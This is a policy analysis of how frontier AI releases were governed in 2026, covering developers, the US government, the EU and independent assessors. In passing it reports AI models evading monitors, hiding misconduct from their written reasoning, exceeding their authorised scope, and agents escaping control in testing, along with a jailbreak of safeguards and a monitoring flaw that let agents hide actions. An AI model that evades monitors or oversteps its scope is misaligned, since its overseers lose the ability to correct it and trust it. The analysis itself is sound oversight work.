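OpenAI found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor, because it was less likely to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed this on release day. It reasoned that the finding came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that alignment was the main protection anyway. This judgement is defensible, but someone had to make it, because the published criteria don't specify how much loss of monitorability a gain in alignment can offset. OpenAI didn't name that person in the September designation or the release-day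 summary. Under the April 2025 framework, it would have been the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had chosen.

### The successor that stayed inside

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the plan. According to Reuters' account, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of "holding back" a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

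Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within scope. The newer model may have been worse at this, or OpenAI may have judged it by a stricter standard after further trouble with its agents in September. The company has not published enough to show which. It gave up a planned launch because of its own test results, which is the best evidence in this period that an internal review can stop a release.

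It is limited evidence, though. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so holding back a successor after one month probably cost less than holding back the flagship would have. The public also learned of the decision from a newspaper. If OpenAI had decided the other way on the same results, outsiders might never have known there was a decision to make.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

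DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for letting anyone download its models, has a harder choice to make because it cannot recall published weights. A year ago it gave little sign of having a procedure. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out in December 2025 that the documentation for its V3.2 model mentioned no safety evaluations. This was normal in China. According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

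On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要*. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek places a new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

A model in L1 is less risky than the strongest open-weight model in DeepSeek's comparison set, and the company may publish its weights after the ordinary assessment. L2 covers models that match or exceed that model's risk but fall short of the frontier. To publish their weights, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its "red lines", test it without the filters that protect the hosted service, consider a staged release and get explicit approval from its ethics committee. It must also favour safeguards that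 still work after someone downloads the model.

L3 is for models at or beyond the frontier in a risk area. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if its analysis shows a margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red line, and it must document that margin internally.

The tiers apply separately to each risk area, so a model with mediocre general scores could still be placed in L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek also assesses each release channel separately, so approval to offer a model on its website or through its API does not authorise it to publish the weights (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). The policy handles expansion after first release better than most of its American counterparts because it treats publishing the weights, the most consequential expansion, as a new decision with its own tests and approval.

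The weak point is the margin from DeepSeek's red lines, which the company acknowledges rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is only beginning. 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify that margin, and outsiders may not see the answer because the policy requires the record to be internal. DeepSeek does promise a model card with each release that summarises the test results and gives the reasons for publishing. That is useful, but the company could write a persuasive summary without giving critics enough detail to check the calculation.

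The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. A committee makes it harder for one executive to push a release through alone. But all of its regular members work for the company that wants to publish the model, and some work on the teams that built it. DeepSeek has not yet named a model that it withheld from download under the policy, so outsiders don't know how the committee behaves when it should refuse a release.

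### What the developer knows and what it earns

The best reason to let developers decide is that they see the evidence first. A developer has the model months before anyone else, and also has the version without safeguards, the training history and the logs. When OpenAI worried that a public benchmark had leaked into Astra's training data, it built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. To do the same, an outside reviewer would have needed access to the model, a reason to suspect the public benchmark and engineers who could build a new one.

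Developers can also act within hours, because they can pause training or restrict a hosted model without asking anyone. They sometimes act against their commercial interest. OpenAI's delays are one example, and 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards.

The objection to letting the developer decide is that it earns money from expansion, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker, for example, has no say in the release. For this reason, 刘 doubts that voluntary commitments will hold once safety and commercial interests conflict. This matters even when the developer acts in good faith, because test results are usually ambiguous and a team that has worked towards a launch date for months will tend to find the reassuring reading more convincing.

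The developer can also change the rules. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, while it was deciding what the existing one required for Astra. The rewrite followed a serious incident and may well make the framework stricter, but OpenAI could also have loosened it, and nobody outside the company would have had the authority to object. The developer also controls the people who apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes, saying the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, management could reorganise the team that assesses catastrophic risk shortly before its hardest assessment yet.

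In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues found that the written rules left developers a great deal of discretion. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

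Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. Without a stated tolerance, an executive who wants to expand deployment can call nearly any remaining risk acceptable without breaking a rule. However, the study graded the companies' written frameworks, so its scores don't measure how carefully the companies act. Several companies have also revised their frameworks since.

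It would make sense to let a developer hold or withdraw a model alone but require someone else's agreement to expand its deployment. Speed matters most when a model has to be held or withdrawn, and the developer's commercial interest makes it unlikely to do that too often. Its conflict of interest is most serious when it wants to expand deployment, which can usually wait a week for a second opinion. The delay would mainly hurt users who need the model urgently, such as defenders with unpatched systems, but a trusted-access tier can serve many of them in the meantime.

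## When a government decides

A government could give a developer that second opinion, but the US government had no formal process for doing so until the summer of 2026. CAISI tested some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, but developers did not have to delay a release if the results were bad. Within four weeks in June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary review, his Commerce Secretary issued a directive that took offline a model already on sale, and officials began approving another model's first users one at a time.

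### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a secret test and a voluntary process around it.

The test is a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides what counts as a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. A developer can ask whether a model still under development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

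Under its last clause, the section does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit to release a model. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review dragged on for 60 days. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

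The 30 days come before the first outside users get the model. The text does not cover the later expansion from trusted partners to the public, which is when unvetted attackers could first use the model. It also does not give anyone the power to object when the 30 days end (a later section covers what happens when a review period expires).

The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology would fall outside it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that the review could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if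 the window was too short.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but says it built "significant institutional architecture" for reviewing models before release. The administration intervened in two releases without waiting for that architecture, before the 60 days were up.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards. US authorities raised no objection when Anthropic announced the release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*,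 which cites a report by The Information.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

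The legal basis was export control. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, identified two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

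Both were legally questionable. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn them. Commerce lifted the controls before the end of the month, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

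An export control is also an odd tool for this risk. Under the letter, a British hospital's security team needed a licence to use Fable, but an American criminal who wanted to misuse it did not. The order stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American.

The government has not published its evidence, so most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's own tests found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. If this is right,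 the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but other laboratories could repeat the test fairly easily if they had the report.

The government restored access in stages, much as a developer would stage a release. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more dangerous version, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable, the safer version, returned to the public the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days passed between the withdrawal and the lifting of the controls.

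During those weeks, officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it addressed the government's security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also wrongly blocked more requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

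Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, put technical staff alongside government evaluators, set aside computing power for government research and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It presented these promises partly as a continuation of existing work. But a company whose main product is offline can't easily refuse such requests, and Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public only weeks earlier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

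### GPT-5.6

In the week of 22 June, while Fable was still offline, Altman told employees that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group at first and would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI had already shared its plan with senior officials when Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

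The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). That article and Altman's memo both describe government approval. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, was vaguer. It mentioned partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only sent officials a list. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step, and Altman wrote that it was "not our preferred long term model".

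CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Nobody published a test result that the models had to achieve, or named the official who could have blocked the release.

The preview went beyond the executive order. Officials were choosing partners before the framework for choosing them existed, and the public had to wait in the meantime, although the order does not provide for a delay between release to partners and release to the public. The preview was still voluntary in that OpenAI could legally have refused. But the same administration had just taken a competitor's best model off the market without explanation, and OpenAI would have been reckless to ignore that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the preview that the order had created a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

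In July the White House denied that it approves releases, responding to the claim that it was choosing who gets access to new models. The denial is defensible as a description of the law for GPT-5.6, which no licence requirement covered. It is harder to reconcile with what Lutnick wrote when he lifted the controls on Anthropic. He said the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

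### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The framework was supposed to formalize these arrangements. An official announced that it was finished in time for the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had still not released it. It remained unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. There appear to have been no reports of its publication since.

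Conner's last question matters outside the United States because the UK's AI Security Institute tests American models before release and has found problems in them. If the framework restricts sharing unreleased models with the institute, the US government will have added its own review but removed the institute's.

There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret. A detailed test of attack skills would help attackers, and developers could train their models to score just below a published threshold. That doesn't justify hiding the rest. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take, how it selects partners and how a developer can contest the result without revealing a single test question. (The White House Accord, whose signatories set dates with officials in December according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*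 (2026), deals with companies' internal controls and auditors.)

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the process has stabilized. Google took part in the voluntary process for Argon and opened the model to paying customers 13 days after announcing it, the same interval as for GPT-5.6. Outsiders have no way to know whether this is a coincidence or officials are following a two-week rule.

### The European Union's powers after release

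The EU covers some of the same decisions in a published law, the AI Act. A developer does not need permission under the Act to release a general-purpose model, but it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

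The Commission can demand documents and test the model, through an API or with the source code. If it has serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to add safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers there binding. A developer that refuses a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge.

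As written, this procedure has much of what the Fable order lacked. The grounds are in the statute, the developer can respond, and the EU's courts can review a decision. The Commission would probably be slower, though. Lutnick acted three days after Fable's release, and the Commission would be very unlikely to complete an evaluation and a dialogue that quickly. If a jailbreak really had exposed dangerous capabilities to millions of people, the American approach would have contained the danger sooner.

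A European restriction also has less reach than a US one. The US government can stop the company itself, while the Commission controls access to a large market but not the place where the model runs. The Commission could stop a company from selling a model in France, but an attacker in a third country could still use it against French targets.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can also sue after something goes wrong. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. His office argued that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous,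 in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

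The suit concerns how OpenAI develops and tests models, not whether it should have released one, but it could still affect later releases. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each of those as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. They could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer, but the order to change practices and the loss of profits are the greater threats to the company.

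Litigation does have an advantage over the June interventions because the state has to make its allegations in public and prove them. Litigation can also extract information. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and his complaint made public the count of more than 80 incidents.

But the suit came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. OpenAI released Astra in the meantime. A lawsuit therefore works mainly as a deterrent, and a weak one when the harm could exceed what the company could pay.

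### Proposals for prior approval

Several proposals would require a developer to satisfy a government before release. The best-known academic one, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), calls for safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting rules that let regulators see what developers are building, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing is one option for enforcement. Under a deployment licence, a developer would need permission to release a new frontier model widely, and would keep the licence only while it met the standards. A development licence would apply earlier, before training.

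"Frontier AI Regulation" did not recommend licensing for the models of 2023, because it could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The paper considered licensing warranted only for the most dangerous activities, where weaker rules seemed inadequate. Models that find thousands of serious software flaws come closer to meeting that condition than any model available then.

If wide release required a licence, a regulator would have to decide whether a developer could expand access from vetted users to the public. To control later expansions, the licence would also have to state what it covers. For instance, a licence for a model with its guardrails on should not let the developer remove them for a new group of users or publish the weights. Otherwise the licence would have the same omission as the developers' own frameworks.

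OpenAI has asked for less than a licence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which it published on the day Trump signed the order, called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. In *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, The Decoder suspected that OpenAI was acting from both real concern and business interest, because a compulsory review favours large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open-weight models out of the US market. The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. A greater weakness is that a developer could do badly on the mandatory test and release the model anyway, unless the law also states who may block a release and on what grounds.

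In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the evening it suspended access, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to how Lutnick had used that power.

Congress had not created such a process when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the proposals in July. The Service identified one bill that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), which is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would cover transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. Any licensing law would also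 face a First Amendment challenge, since requiring permission before publication looks like prior restraint. A carefully designed scheme would probably survive, particularly if it covered model weights but not algorithms or research papers.

### How good a decision-maker is a government?

The first argument for letting a government decide is accountability, because the people a bad release would harm can vote in elections but have no say in who sits on OpenAI's safety committee or what it decides. OpenAI itself argues that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety.

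Governments also know things that developers don't. The NSA knows a good deal about what foreign intelligence services can already do and which American systems they have entered. A developer can measure how well its model finds flaws, but it can't easily tell whether a hostile state would gain much from the model or whether particular defenders need it urgently. The answers affect how long a trusted-access stage should last and who should be in it.

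The government's technical capacity is much less certain. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for the benchmark. Anthropic has offered staff and computing power to help government evaluators. This help is useful, and perhaps unavoidable while the companies have the best engineers and most of the chips, but it makes the government dependent on a company it is reviewing.

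It was also unclear in June which officials spoke for the government. Some had worked with Anthropic to test Fable before launch, and others had it taken down three days later. Two White House offices arranged the GPT-5.6 preview, and then the Commerce Secretary told OpenAI that it needed more signatures. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, but nobody is named to decide whether those models may go to more users. A developer will reasonably keep asking until nobody objects, which gives a veto to whichever official is most worried or most hostile.

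Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Anthropic sued over the label.

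The evidence that this happened in June is mixed. The administration also restricted OpenAI's flagship, which it had no reason to do if it only wanted to punish Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request before launch, while Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties after launch. The later discovery of the Amazon jailbreak could explain that difference. However, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken a hands-off role. This reduced friction between the two sides, although who sits in the meeting shouldn't affect whether a model is safe to release.

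Governments have their own stake in expansion. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An agency that wants a powerful hacking model for its operations may be in no hurry to give it to the people defending its targets. California's interest is financial. An August report put AI-related venture capital in the state at $366 billion for 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued one of those companies, but a state that relies on their growth for its budget may find it harder to refuse them a licence than to sue them after an attack.

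## Independent boards and outside assessors

Developers earn money from an expansion, and governments have their own uses for the models. A body with neither interest might judge an expansion more fairly. Companies, the White House and state legislators have all set up or proposed such bodies, which they usually call independent oversight.

An independent board or outside assessor can have one or more of four powers. It can advise the decision-maker, who may ignore the advice. It can publish its opinion. It can certify that a model or company meets a standard, which matters if a law, an insurer or a customer relies on the certificate. It can block an expansion by refusing consent. When a body has several of these powers, the one that matters here is the one that most directly affects a release.

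### The committee that can halt an OpenAI release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block model releases. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent set out the committee's authority in September 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers one of their conditions for not objecting to the change.

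The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee under the nonprofit's board and preserves its existing "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which is secured by a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety questions, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching terms.

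The committee has made some use of its power. Its chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of campaigners who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, found this encouraging but noted that little is known about when and why the committee acted.

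The same campaigners found several weaknesses. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. In September every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The two newest directors run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The agreement required a second nonprofit-only director by late October, but OpenAI had not yet named one. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

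OpenAI also hasn't published the contract, so outsiders don't know which actions count as "relating to safety and security". Releasing a new flagship model presumably counts, but admitting ten times as many alpha testers to an existing model might not. The committee can't refuse an expansion that isn't submitted to it.

When OpenAI restructured, the critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. Two requested delays partly counter this criticism. The July attack on Hugging Face is harder for the committee's defenders to explain. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that the evaluation did not have to be stopped. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew. IBTimes UK reported that in November Bonta, whose office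 had negotiated California's agreement a year earlier, sued both the nonprofit and the company.

### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI earlier had a joint Deployment Safety Board that could block deployments. OpenAI said in 2023 that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability.

In late 2022, Microsoft ran small tests of its Bing search engine in India that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The board had not reviewed them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the tests public through the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that they had and said the board had approved them afterwards. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed approval only because an employee stopped one of them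 leaving a directors' meeting.

The board could block the model only if Microsoft asked for permission, and nothing technical prevented the model from running without approval. A trial on a small share of users in one country is the first stage of a deployment, but it is easy to treat as engineering. An approval rule therefore has to state how many users a trial can include before it needs approval. The rule also works better if the people who control the servers can't switch on a new stage without a recorded approval.

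### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a mostly advisory role in release decisions. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in the company choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees elect their own successors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

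The company's 2025 policy required management to tell the Trust before a release, but not to get its agreement. The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board, and it could use that power against a management that kept making reckless releases. This remedy is slow and would do little about an expansion planned within days.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four research organisations, which it called embedded assessors. The terms below come mainly from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

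| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and saved training versions, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
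| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents, researchers | Findings, but not results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Internal models and systems, in unspecified detail | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo, METR and Transluce are among the bodies that publish, while Goodfire is closer to an adviser. No published term lets any of them stop a training run or a release. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the full reports and can speak to the assessors directly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). This may prove the most useful part of the programme, because it puts people who have examined the evidence in touch with people who can block a release.

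Apollo's right to publish has limits. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal weakens its conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

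Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Developers also have a legitimate worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival.

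How much the missing access matters depends on the question. To find out whether training taught a model to deceive, Apollo needs saved versions of the model and training records far more than office chat. If the question is whether a manager overrode a warning to meet a launch date, the chat could be the best evidence. None of the four has the job of investigating such overrides, and, as thezvi points out, none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce comes nearest, because it and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include how test results inform release decisions.

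In a trial of such access, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

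The assessors also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR had done better earlier in the year in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where noted, the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions. Every assessment could include a statement like this without revealing a developer's secrets.

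### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented the November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed the Accord on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the Accord, which is voluntary, the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all three.

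The auditor's role is close to certification, since it assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. But a bad result leads only to a report to the board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. It therefore has a duty to follow up, but no stated power to hold a release until the problem is fixed. Unless a company adds that power, as OpenAI's agreements with the states already do, the committee can only advise.

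CNA reported that officials and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have the standards to audit against.

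### Certificates and auditors in state law

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That would have given them a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. A state that designates certifiers therefore has to be willing to revoke the designation of one that is too lenient.

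The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would make auditors who carry out AI audits required by state law enrol with a state agency, where the public could report auditor misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 introduces outside auditing for frontier developers.

An outside audit is limited by the standard it checks against. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of outside assessment as confirmation, in which the assessor checks how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. This is valuable because it would catch a company that skipped a promised test. But the developers' frameworks don't clearly require a new review when only the number of users grows, so an auditor who checks only compliance could pass a company that added millions of users without reviewing the expansion.

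### How a clinical trial watches itself

Medicine has a well-tested advisory body, the data monitoring committee, which has no power to make decisions itself. In a large drug trial, the patients, their doctors and the company running the trial usually don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting the comparison treatment, but the committee does. It typically consists of a few clinicians and at least one statistician, none of whom works for the company or has a stake in the result.

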